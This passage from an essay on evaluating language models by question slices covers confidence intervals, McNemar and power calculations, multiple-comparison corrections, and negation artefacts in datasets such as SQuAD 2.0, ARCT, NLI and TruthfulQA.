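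Logic problems can also be hard without requiring extra steps. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* deliberately uses one-step inferences. A typical problem states that adults have driving licences and that Mary doesn't have one, then asks whether it is reasonable to conclude provisionally that Mary isn't an adult. Models gave different answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that scored above 75 percent when they answered directly. The difficulty lies in understanding what one can conclude from a general statement with exceptions, and dividing the problem into steps doesn't remove it.

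In the gastroenterology exam, the two models that write out their reasoning, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had their largest advantage on "bait-and-switch" questions. They got 86.8 percent of these right, compared with 75.5 percent for the other three models. Simsek and colleagues attribute this to filtering out irrelevant information. The only other significant advantage was on plainly worded questions. Two-step questions should have benefited most, but the advantage there was not significant.

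### Difficult wording as a flaw in a test

Exam designers have long separated the difficulty of a question's wording from the difficulty of what it tests. They call the skill a test should measure the "construct", and anything else that makes a question harder "construct-irrelevant". A maths problem in convoluted English measures reading as well as maths, so a good exam writer simplifies the English.

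Abedi and Lord (2001), in *The Language Factor in Mathematics Tests*, rewrote maths problems from a national American test in plainer language, without changing the mathematical steps, and gave both versions to 1,174 eighth-grade students. Scores on the plainer version were slightly higher, and students in low-level and average maths classes were among those who gained most. An analyst who found lower scores on the original problems with complex wording might have concluded that those students struggled with multi-step maths, when part of their difficulty was the wording.

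Exam makers have also tried to predict from a question's wording how much work it takes to answer. Unlike the founding papers, *Using Linguistic Features to Predict the Response Process Complexity* (Yaneva, Jurich and colleagues, 2021) had an independent measure of that work. It grouped questions from a large medical licensing exam by how difficult candidates found them and how long candidates took, then looked for linguistic features that separated the demanding questions from the rest. The number of ambiguous medical terms helped explain the difference beyond simple features such as word count, but predicting which group a single question belonged to was still difficult. Time and difficulty are measured from people answering the questions, but they aren't the same as reasoning steps, since candidates also slow down for long texts and unfamiliar terms.

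Whether a marker's difficulty is a flaw depends on the researcher's claim. A test of whether a model handles negation is meant to measure that difficulty, so it only needs questions in which the negation changes the answer. The DRAGON paper makes a broader claim about multi-step reasoning. A lower score on negated questions is evidence for that claim only if those questions take more steps, and nobody has yet published step labels for them.

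## Slice sizes, error bars and comparisons between models

On the 83 negated questions in *GreaseLM*, the reported percentages correspond to 58 correct answers for GreaseLM, 55 for QA-GNN and 53 for RoBERTa. We should check whether chance alone could produce leads of three and five questions before asking whether they reflect reasoning.

### The error bar on one score

It may seem odd to attach uncertainty to a score on a fixed list of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies it by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that someone could have written. The score then estimates the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and its standard error measures how far such estimates typically stray:

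standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions)

GreaseLM's accuracy on the 83 negation questions is 69.9 percent, with a standard error of √(0.699 × 0.301 ÷ 83), or about 5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 60 to 80 percent. Intervals built this way should contain the true accuracy in 95 percent of samples.

With small slices they contain it less often. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. The formula also breaks down at the extremes, since a model that gets every question right receives an interval of zero width. They point out that a large benchmark doesn't escape the problem once someone divides it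 into small parts. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for accuracy p, n questions and z = 1.96 is

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval shifts the centre slightly towards 50 percent and never extends past 0 or 100. These are the intervals for the two smallest slices in the GreaseLM table:

| Slice | Model | Right | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
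|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (83 questions) | RoBERTa-large | 53 | 63.8 | 53.1 to 73.4 |
| | QA-GNN | 55 | 66.2 | 55.6 to 75.5 |
| | GreaseLM | 58 | 69.9 | 59.3 to 78.7 |
| 4 prepositional phrases (59 questions) | RoBERTa-large | 41 | 69.5 | 56.9 to 79.7 |
| | QA-GNN | 48 | 81.4 | 69.6 to 89.3 |
| | GreaseLM | 50 | 84.7 | 73.5 to 91.8 |

The intervals account only for the chance selection of questions in the slice. Training adds more variation, because the same system trained twice gets different questions right. GreaseLM's score on the full development set had a spread of 0.5 points across runs. If differences between runs affect questions independently, the spread on 83 questions is nearly four times as large, about 1.9 points. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN scored 67.8 percent with a spread of 2.75 points, and RoBERTa scored 64.8 percent with a spread of 2.37, so each spread is almost as large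 as the difference between the systems.

Large language models vary in a similar way from one attempt to the next. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of whether models reject flawed items. In one family of 18 items, Claude Opus 5 rejected a similar number each time, nine and then eight, but gave the same verdict on only 11.

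Asking each question several times and averaging the results removes some of this noise. In one of Miller's worked examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. But ten answers to the same question aren't fully independent, so they can't be counted as ten questions. Questions that share a passage or a patient's record aren't fully independent either. Miller found that allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

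### One model on two groups of questions

When a study compares one model's scores on marked and unmarked questions, the two groups are separate, so their errors combine:

standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)

In the paper by Hao and colleagues, QA-GNN scored 5.9 points lower on the 114 negated questions than on the other 1,107. The standard error of that difference is 4.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 14.5. QA-GNN may well be less accurate on negated questions, but these scores alone don't establish it.

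Anyone planning such a comparison can work out in advance how many questions it needs. The usual target is 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if it is really there, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. To detect 70 against 80 percent in two groups of equal size:

questions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

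A marked slice is usually much smaller than the rest of the benchmark, and the large comparison group helps a little. With 1,100 unmarked questions, about 186 marked ones are enough to detect the same difference. GreaseLM had only 83, so with 80 percent accuracy on the other questions, the gap would have to be at least about 15 points to be detected. The study of Thai medical questions had 24 negatively worded questions out of 282, enough to detect only a gap of about 29 points or more.

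### Two models on the same questions

When two models answer the same questions, their scores aren't independent, because both tend to get the easy ones right and the obscure ones wrong. Those questions don't show which model is better, so a paired test uses only the questions that exactly one model answers correctly.

The standard choice for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test. Here is an invented result for 200 questions, on which model A scores 75 percent and model B 67 percent:

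| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 126 | 24 |
| A wrong | 8 | 42 |

The models differ on 32 questions. If they were equally good, each of these would be like a coin toss, and A should win about 16. It won 24. With b for A's wins and c for B's, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (16 − 1)² ÷ 32 = 7.0

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that equally good models would produce a result this lopsided less than 5 percent of the time. Treating the two scores as separate samples ignores which questions each model got right. The 8-point difference then has an interval from −0.9 to 16.9, which includes zero.

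The formula is only approximate when there are few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows a common rule and uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when there are fewer than 25.

GreaseLM's leads on negation, five questions over RoBERTa and three over QA-GNN, can't be significant at the 5 percent level in an exact test, however the answers overlapped. The paper doesn't report which questions each system got right, but the evidence for GreaseLM is strongest if the other model got no question right that GreaseLM got wrong. Even then, the two-sided probability is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625 for a lead of five and 0.25 for a lead of three. A lead must be at least six questions to be significant at this level.

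GreaseLM correctly answers four more questions than QA-GNN among those with hedges, four more among those with two prepositional phrases, four more among those with three, and two more among those with four. It answers two fewer correctly among questions with no prepositional phrases. Only its lead of 13 on the 429 questions with one prepositional phrase could be statistically significant, and only if one model was right and the other wrong on no more than about 37 of them.

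Recent benchmarks use the paired test more routinely. *DRBENCHER* (2026) uses 268 questions that require identifying an entity and then calculating something about it. Claude Opus 4.6 got 20.1 percent right, significantly more than GPT-5.2 (10.6 percent) but not significantly more than Gemini Flash (18.4 percent). *SudoBench* (2026), which has only 45 paired scenarios, lists the smallest difference its test can detect for each possible number of disagreements.

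Readers can run McNemar's test only if they have each model's result on every question. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) provides raw scores for all 19 models it evaluates, along with Wilson intervals and McNemar tests. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can use such scores to do most of the calculations described here.

### Gains, not scores

A new system that beats the baseline on every type of question will also beat it on negated questions. To show that it has improved at negation in particular, researchers need to find a larger gain on those questions than on the rest.

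QA-GNN gained 4.6 points over RoBERTa on negated questions and 4.7 overall, so taken alone, this comparison shows a general improvement rather than one specific to negation. Yasunaga and colleagues were instead comparing QA-GNN with MHGRN, which gained 2.4 points over RoBERTa overall but only 0.6 on negation. From MHGRN to QA-GNN, accuracy rose 2.3 points overall and 4.0 on negation, as one would expect if connecting the text to the graph helps with negation.

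Whether 4.0 is really more than 2.3 depends on the size of the slice, which the paper doesn't give. The standard error of a gain is

√((D − G²) ÷ n)

where G is the gain and D is the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. If D is 20 percent, about what one gets from two models with 70 percent accuracy whose results correlate at 0.5, and the slice has 115 questions, a gain of 4.0 points is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The reading in favour of QA-GNN is reasonable, but the evidence for it amounts to four or five questions.

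GreaseLM's argument about prepositional phrases has the same weakness. The model gained 2.4 points over QA-GNN on the 975 questions with one to four phrases and lost 1.0 on the 210 without any. With D at 20 percent again, the difference between those changes is 3.3 points, give or take 6.7. Noise could also explain why the JointLK and QAT papers found opposite patterns when they split the same questions at seven entities. Even if the two groups were equal in size, the difference between their gains would be uncertain by about 5 points, and the papers' differences were 1.0 and 3.5.

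DRAGON's gains are larger. These are its leads in points over each of the three baselines:

| Slice | Over RoBERTa | Over QA-GNN | Over GreaseLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 13.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Conjunction | 8.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Hedge | 8.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| No prepositional phrases | 11.5 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 1 prepositional phrase | 7.2 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 2 prepositional phrases | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
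| 3 prepositional phrases | 7.8 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| More than 10 entities | 9.0 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The DRAGON paper (Yasunaga et al.) bases its claim about reasoning on the first column. If phrases add reasoning steps and DRAGON is better at reasoning, its gain should grow with the number of phrases. Instead, the gain is largest on questions with no phrases and only 6.7 points on those with two. A system that simply knew more everyday facts could produce this pattern.

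The other two columns fit the claim better. DRAGON's largest gains over both earlier graph systems are on questions with negation and questions with three phrases. The last column also isolates the effect of the new pretraining better than a comparison with RoBERTa does, because GreaseLM has the same architecture as DRAGON.

DRAGON's lead on negation is also unlikely to be luck. The paper doesn't give the size of this slice either, but the scores are consistent with 149 questions, of which RoBERTa got 92 right, each graph system 97 and DRAGON 112. If so, DRAGON's lead of 20 questions over RoBERTa is significant unless one model was right and the other wrong on more than 94 of the 149. DRAGON is therefore probably better than RoBERTa on negated questions, but its gain there isn't clearly larger than its typical gain of about 8 points. If the two models differed in this way on 30 percent of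 the questions, the interval for the gain on negation runs from about 5 to 22 points, which easily includes 8.

### Floors and ceilings

Points also mean different things at different levels of accuracy. A model at 97 percent can't gain 5 points. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Doubling the odds has very different effects in points:

| Accuracy before | Odds before | Odds after | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
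|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 82% | 12 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 95% | 5 |

A baseline usually does worse on negated questions, so a new system has more room to improve there. The choice of measure can therefore change which group of questions appears to improve more. Suppose accuracy rises from 50 to 60 percent on negated questions and from 90 to 95 percent on the others. The gain on negated questions is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer rise more on the others (by a factor of 2.1 against 1.5).

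DRAGON's gains over RoBERTa differ less between slices when measured in odds than in percentage points. Its odds of answering correctly were 1.88 times RoBERTa's on negation, 1.81 times on questions without prepositional phrases and 1.73 times on questions with more than ten entities. It also removed 35 percent of RoBERTa's errors in each of those three slices. Measured this way, negation no longer stands out, though the results on questions with many entities appear to support the DRAGON paper's argument better than they did in percentage points. Neither scale is correct in general, so a claim that a gain is specific to a marker is safest when it holds on both.

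When accuracy is close to 100%, no scale helps, because too few errors are left to compare. The four models tested on Japan's medical exam each missed between 22 and 35 of 793 questions. If a tenth of the questions contained a negation, each model would get about two to four of those wrong, and doubling that error rate would add only a few more mistakes. At low accuracy, two models that both guess on a slice will score about the same there, however much they differ elsewhere.

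### Many slices

The DRAGON table has eight columns and three baselines, which makes 24 comparisons. If DRAGON were no better than the baselines and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71 percent

The comparisons aren't independent, because the slices overlap and DRAGON is in all of them, so the real figure is somewhat lower. This doesn't cast doubt on DRAGON's overall superiority, since it led in all 24 comparisons. It is risky, though, to pick out the largest gain and explain it. If the true gain were 8 points in each of eight independent slices, measured with a standard error of 4 points, the largest measured gain would still average nearly 14 points. Most of DRAGON's slices are probably large enough to have smaller errors than that, but the negation slice is small, and the paper quotes the gain on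 that slice.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 24 comparisons would need a probability below 0.0021. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It applies that threshold to the smallest probability, 0.05 ÷ 23 to the next, and so on until one fails. Both limit the chance of any false finding. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

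probability ≤ q × rank ÷ number of tests

where q is the tolerated share, often 5 or 10 percent. The researcher reports that result and all those ranked above it.

*SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle individual characters, applies a Bonferroni correction to its headline results and also releases Benjamini-Hochberg values for the same family of 197 comparisons. The study that retested Opus 5 applies Holm's method to 40 McNemar tests and states which were planned before data collection. Stating this matters as much as the correction, because readers can't correct for comparisons that a paper leaves out.

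### Slices found by search

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduces Edisa, a program that finds slices automatically. Edisa groups items that have similar meanings, errors and model confidence scores, and flags the groups with low accuracy. To explain each group, it then looks for features that are unusually common in it, from a list of 38 that includes negation and multiple prepositions. In a test of grammatical judgement, one group of errors consisted of sentences with misplaced prepositions, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on".

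Hua and colleagues test whether the groups predict errors in new data, but the explanations come from the same data they used to tune Edisa. With 38 features and many groups, some features will be common in some groups by chance, so a claim such as "this model fails on negation" would need a fresh test.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure, JANUS, for deciding which patterns to believe. The researcher fixes a list of yes/no features in advance and splits the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half.

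1. On the discovery half, JANUS calculates the lift of each feature, which is the model's error rate on questions with the feature minus its error rate on the others.
2. It makes decoys by shuffling a feature's yes/no labels among the questions. A decoy has the same number of yeses as the real feature but can be related to the errors only by chance.
3. It looks for the lowest threshold on the size of the lift at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10 percent.
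4. It tests the features above the threshold on the holdout half. A feature passes if its lift has the same sign there and is at least 10 points.

The estimate in the third step is

(number of features ÷ number of decoys) × decoys above the threshold ÷ features above the threshold

For example, suppose there are 10 features and 200 decoys, and six features and 12 decoys exceed a threshold. That threshold gives (10 ÷ 200) × 12 ÷ 6 = 10 percent, which just passes.

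Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions they had made. In each, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a code by following links between tables. The model got 65 percent wrong when the final stage took three lookups and 7.5 percent wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this feature and five others, four of which combined it with other features.

JANUS confirmed no findings on two public benchmarks, using a sample of 150 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and 115 questions about documents from LongBench v2. The features tested on MuSiQue included the number of hops. In the LongBench set, the search program SliceLine had found groups with error rates of up to 93 percent, against 51 percent overall. JANUS didn't test those exact combinations. In a related analysis, 20 of 34 features had a lift of at least 10 points on the discovery half, but only one exceeded 95 percent of the decoys.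 That feature was the density of entity phrases, a count of the kind used as a marker in these accuracy breakdowns. Questions with a high density had an error rate 36 points lower than the others on the discovery half, but the difference shrank to 5 points on the holdout half.

JANUS is easy to understand, but the experiments don't show that it is better than older methods. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern existed, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6 to 8.5 percent of trials. Benjamini-Hochberg with the same holdout check did so in about 1.5 percent. In the table-lookup test, both methods had picked the same six features.

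At these sample sizes, failing to confirm a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. In simulations with a real difference of 15 points, JANUS found it less than 10 percent of the time. Its detection rate reached 80 percent only for differences of about 36 points or more, far larger than any gap between marked and unmarked questions in the CommonsenseQA analyses. Someone who wants to test negation on a few hundred questions should therefore choose it beforehand and test it alone.

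### Shares of errors

A different kind of claim avoids slices and starts from the mistakes: "40 percent of the model's errors involve negation." It sounds like evidence that negation causes errors, but if 40 percent of all the questions involve negation, the model does no worse on them than on the rest. The informative figure is a ratio:

error rate with the marker ÷ overall error rate = share of errors with the marker ÷ share of questions with the marker

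In the results from Hao and colleagues, QA-GNN made 278 errors, 32 of them (11.5 percent) on negated questions. Negated questions made up 9.3 percent of the set, so their share of the errors was 1.2 times their share of the set.

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-small, a small language model, on AddSent, a set of reading questions whose passages contain an added sentence meant to mislead. They found negation in 845 of the model's 2,089 errors (40.4 percent) and called it the "single largest vulnerability", but they don't say how many of the test questions involve negation.

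Their other figures narrow it down. A breakdown by question complexity covers 3,560 questions and has exactly 2,089 errors, so the overall error rate is 58.7 percent. At least 845 of the 3,560 must involve negation, which is 24 percent. What the 40.4 percent means depends on how many more there are:

| Questions with negation | Share of all questions | Error rate with negation | Error rate without |
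|---|---|---|---|
| 845 (the minimum) | 24% | 100% | 46% |
| 1,438 | 40% | 59% | 59% |
| 1,800 | 51% | 47% | 71% |

The paper gives a base rate only for its training data, where about 7.6 percent of examples contain negation. On the test set, negation is at most 1.7 times as common among errors as among all examples, although comparing its 40.4 percent share of errors with the training rate would suggest a ratio of five. The labels are also doubtful, since one of the paper's examples of negation confusion contains no negation word.

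Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh then trained a larger model with extra examples aimed at negation, and its accuracy rose by 0.5 points. Training aimed at confusion between entities, which they had found in only 29.9 percent of errors, raised it by 1.46 points. They suggest that their earlier training had already taught the larger model to handle most negation. Negation may instead have been common in the test without ever being a major cause of the errors. Counting how many of the 1,471 questions ELECTRA-small answered correctly involve negation would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

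## Dataset artefacts that accompany the markers

An accuracy gap too large to be chance may still come from the question writers' habits. To write a false statement or an unanswerable question, a writer can add "not" or "never" to a true statement or an ordinary question. If enough writers do this, the word itself predicts the answer, and a model can learn that association without learning what negation means. This regularity is an artefact of how people built the dataset. Like any cue that accompanies a marker, it usually raises accuracy on the marked questions.

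### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD is a reading test in which a model answers each question by copying a stretch of text from a Wikipedia paragraph. For version 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, so that models would have to recognise when to abstain. They paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour and asked them to spend seven minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five of these questions. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, which also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One worker read that several hospital pharmacies had decided to outsource high-risk preparations, and asked what types of pharmacy functions "have never been outsourced".

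Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that the writer had inserted or removed a negation in 9 percent of them. Ordinary questions contain so few negations that even this small share was enough to skew the questions containing one toward being unanswerable. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, counted how many training questions with "n't" or "never" were unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and four other reading datasets. They also trained a copy of BERT on each dataset and negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The last two columns are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

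| Training data | "n't" questions that are unanswerable | "never" questions that are unanswerable | F1, original questions | F1, negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85% | 89% | 75.6 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 31% | 48% | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 37% | 34% | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 17% | 17% | 33.3 | 16.1 |
| NewsQA | 14% | 6% | 60.1 | 52.3 |

Sen and Saffari scored the negated questions against the original answers, so lower scores in the last column are better. They calculated that the model trained on SQuAD 2.0 repeated its original answer less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 94 percent for the other models. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that SQuAD 2.0 teaches models to understand negation.

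The artefact is a likelier explanation. Only a third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable (43,498 of 130,319). For the share to reach 85 percent among questions with "n't", the contraction must be about 11 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones:

(85 ÷ 15) ÷ (33.4 ÷ 66.6) ≈ 11

A model that has learned to abstain whenever a question contains "n't" or "never" will almost never repeat the original answer. It would also abstain on negated questions that can be answered from the paragraph, such as which of two brothers wasn't a king, but the experiment had no separate score for such questions.

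The published percentages probably understate the contrast. They compare each negated score with the model's score on the whole test set, but half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions were unanswerable even before negation. A model that abstained on every negated question would match the original answer on that half and score about 50. A score of 2.0 therefore suggests that the negated scores cover only the answerable questions. Sen and Saffari give baselines for answerable questions in another experiment. Measured against those, the SQuAD model still repeats its answer less than 3 percent of the time, and the other four do so 79 to 98 percent of the time.

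The model may be reacting to more than the word "never". *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2023) proposes that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence that shares the most words with the question, then abstain or answer based mainly on that sentence. The paper tests this with a "negation attack", designed to make models abstain on answerable questions, and the results fit the proposal.

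Sen and Saffari advised people who build datasets to include variations such as negated questions, and to check whether models can score well on corrupted or incomplete input. They didn't repair SQuAD 2.0 themselves. Other researchers later built a reading test specifically for negation, *CONDAQA* (2022), with 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that together contain more than 200 different negation cues.

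### "Not" in argument comprehension

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a reason, a claim and two possible "warrants", the unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT got 77 percent of the test items right in its best run, three points below people untrained in the task. Niven and Kao (2019) found this surprising in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied.

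The easiest way to write two warrants with opposite implications is to put a "not" in one of them. Niven and Kao measured how much a model could gain from such a cue:

applicability = number of items in which the cue is in one warrant but not the other

productivity = share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct

coverage = applicability ÷ number of items in the dataset

With two options, any productivity above 50 percent is useful. "Not" was the strongest single-word cue they found, with a coverage of 64 percent and a productivity of 61 percent over the whole dataset. These figures also give the score of a rule that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses when the cue doesn't apply:

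accuracy = coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 50

The rule would score 60 percent on the training items (0.66 × 65 + 0.34 × 50) and 51.5 percent on the test items, where productivity was only 52 percent. The word "not" by itself therefore explains very little of BERT's 77 percent, although people often cite this case as if it explained the score. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the reasons or claims, its best run still reached 71 percent, so BERT must have combined many weak cues. They found other cues in common words such as "is" and "do" and in pairs such as "will not", and noted that BERT relied on the strongest cue less than simpler models did.

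They argued that cues account for all of BERT's score. Its best score was six points higher on the full input than on the warrants alone, and they explained this gap by adding the gain from including the reason (four points) to the gain from including the claim (two points). This calculation is not robust because it uses the best of 20 runs. In the median run, BERT did worse with the reason and warrants (57.4 percent) than with the warrants alone (67.5 percent).

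Niven and Kao's second test is much more convincing. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. A model that uses only the warrants will choose the same warrant both times, so it will get exactly one of the two right. BERT averaged 50.4 percent on this balanced set, and its best run reached 53.3 percent. They recommended that researchers use the balanced set from then on.

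### Negation and contradiction

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or must be false (contradiction). For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker's contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

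Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67 percent of SNLI correctly and about 53 percent of MultiNLI, when always choosing the commonest label would get about 35. To find the cues, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict:

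PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word and label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) ]

"Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs in a MultiNLI training set were entailments with one of these words. Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. An ordinary negation slice would average these neutral pairs with the contradictions, which the negation word makes easy.

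New pairs can show how much the original scores depended on such regularities. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Reddy and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on the usual development sets and on newer pairs with negation. Its accuracy fell from 89.5 percent on the usual pairs to 44.2 percent on the new ones for SNLI, and from 83.0 to 60.6 percent for MultiNLI. The new pairs may be harder for other reasons too, but drops this large make it difficult to argue that BERT had learned negation from the original data.

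Gururangan and colleagues released "Hard" versions of both test sets, which contain only the items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5 percent on all of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the Hard part. They warned against using the same filter to clean training data. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and make it a cue for those labels. They preferred to balance each cue across the labels, as Niven and Kao later did for arguments. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. In the dataset's two later rounds, RoBERTa given both premise and hypothesis did little better than a hypothesis-only model.

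### Baselines to run inside each slice

Checking a whole dataset for artefacts can miss those in marked questions, which are too rare to change the overall accuracy much. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a model to predict from the question alone whether a SQuAD 2.0 question was answerable. It was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 94.1 percent for a model that also read the paragraph. They suggested that the crowdworkers had made the unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones. That seems true in general, but among training questions with "n't", the contraction alone is enough to predict answerability correctly 85 percent of the time.

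Researchers should therefore run these checks separately for every slice they report:

1. Compare the distribution of correct answers in the slice with that in the rest of the questions. Use the test questions, since the proportions can differ from those in training. If "n't" is also 11 times as common among unanswerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set, where half the questions are unanswerable, then about 92 percent of the "n't" questions there have no answer.
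2. Score a marker-only classifier, which always gives the answer that was commonest for that marker in the training data.
3. Score a partial-input baseline, a model that sees only part of each item. It needs its own training run on the reduced items, because a model trained on full items may simply be confused when something is missing.
4. Report how far the full model exceeds both scores, and its accuracy for each correct answer separately.

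As an example, take 100 questions with "n't", 85 of which are unanswerable. The results for the three trained models are invented.

| | Unanswerable, right (of 85) | Answerable, right (of 15) | Score | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unanswerable" | 85 | 0 | 85 | 50 |
| Question-only model | 83 | 3 | 86 | 59 |
| Model A | 80 | 8 | 88 | 74 |
| Model B | 84 | 4 | 88 | 63 |

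Suppose models A and B both score 75 on the remaining questions, 13 points below their score on negated ones. If half of the remaining questions are unanswerable, always abstaining would score 50 on them. The models would then beat that rule by 25 points on the remaining questions but by only 3 on negated ones, even though the usual reading of their scores is that they are better at negated questions.

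The models also differ in a way that the three points don't show. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge why AI agents fail, compares a model with a simple predictor by reporting both counts used in McNemar's test, the number of items that only the model gets right and the number that only the predictor gets right. Against the rule, these counts are 8 and 5 for model A and 4 and 1 for model B. Neither lead is significant in an exact test. However, model A found the answer to 8 of the 15 answerable questions, where the rule always fails, so it probably makes more use of the paragraph than model B does. This is uncertain too, because with only 15 questions the Wilson interval for 8 correct answers runs from 30 to 75 percent. Reporting only those 15 questions would be a mistake, because a model that never abstained could do well on them and fail the other 85.

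An artefact matters most for a model trained on the dataset. Large language models often answer benchmark questions without such training, so they may never learn the cue. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes asked GPT-5.2 to judge 235 true statements from linguistics articles and a false version of each. In one experiment, they made the false versions by simple negation. At most 50 of the true statements contain a negation, so if all 235 false versions contain one, a rule that calls negated statements false and all others true would be right at least 89 percent of the time (420 of 470). GPT-5.2 scored 70.2 percent, so it evidently wasn't following that rule. It scored 72.1 percent in a second experiment, where the false versions mostly avoided "no" and "not".

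Catalán Gris and Gerdes also trained classifiers on surface features to check for cues, and the best reached 51 percent. This result can't rule out a negation artefact, because the 88 statements in the check were chosen so that true and false statements contained negation equally often, which removed any such cue before training.

### Answering from the options alone

In a multiple-choice test such as CommonsenseQA, a "not" in the question can't predict which of the five options is correct, so a marker-only classifier scores no better than chance. The cues are in the options, so the natural partial-input baseline is a model that is given only the options. None of the three founding papers reports this baseline for its slices.

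In TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, negation and hedging both hint at which answers are true. According to *judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones, and the true answers also contain slightly more hedging. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reports that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6 percent accuracy on the multiple-choice version without using the question. The benchmark's makers responded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer, matched as closely as they could in format and length.

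A language model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be doing something more sophisticated than a decision tree that counts words. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the options from three benchmarks and hid the questions. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. With the questions hidden, letting the models reason first improved their accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 of 36 when they could see the questions.

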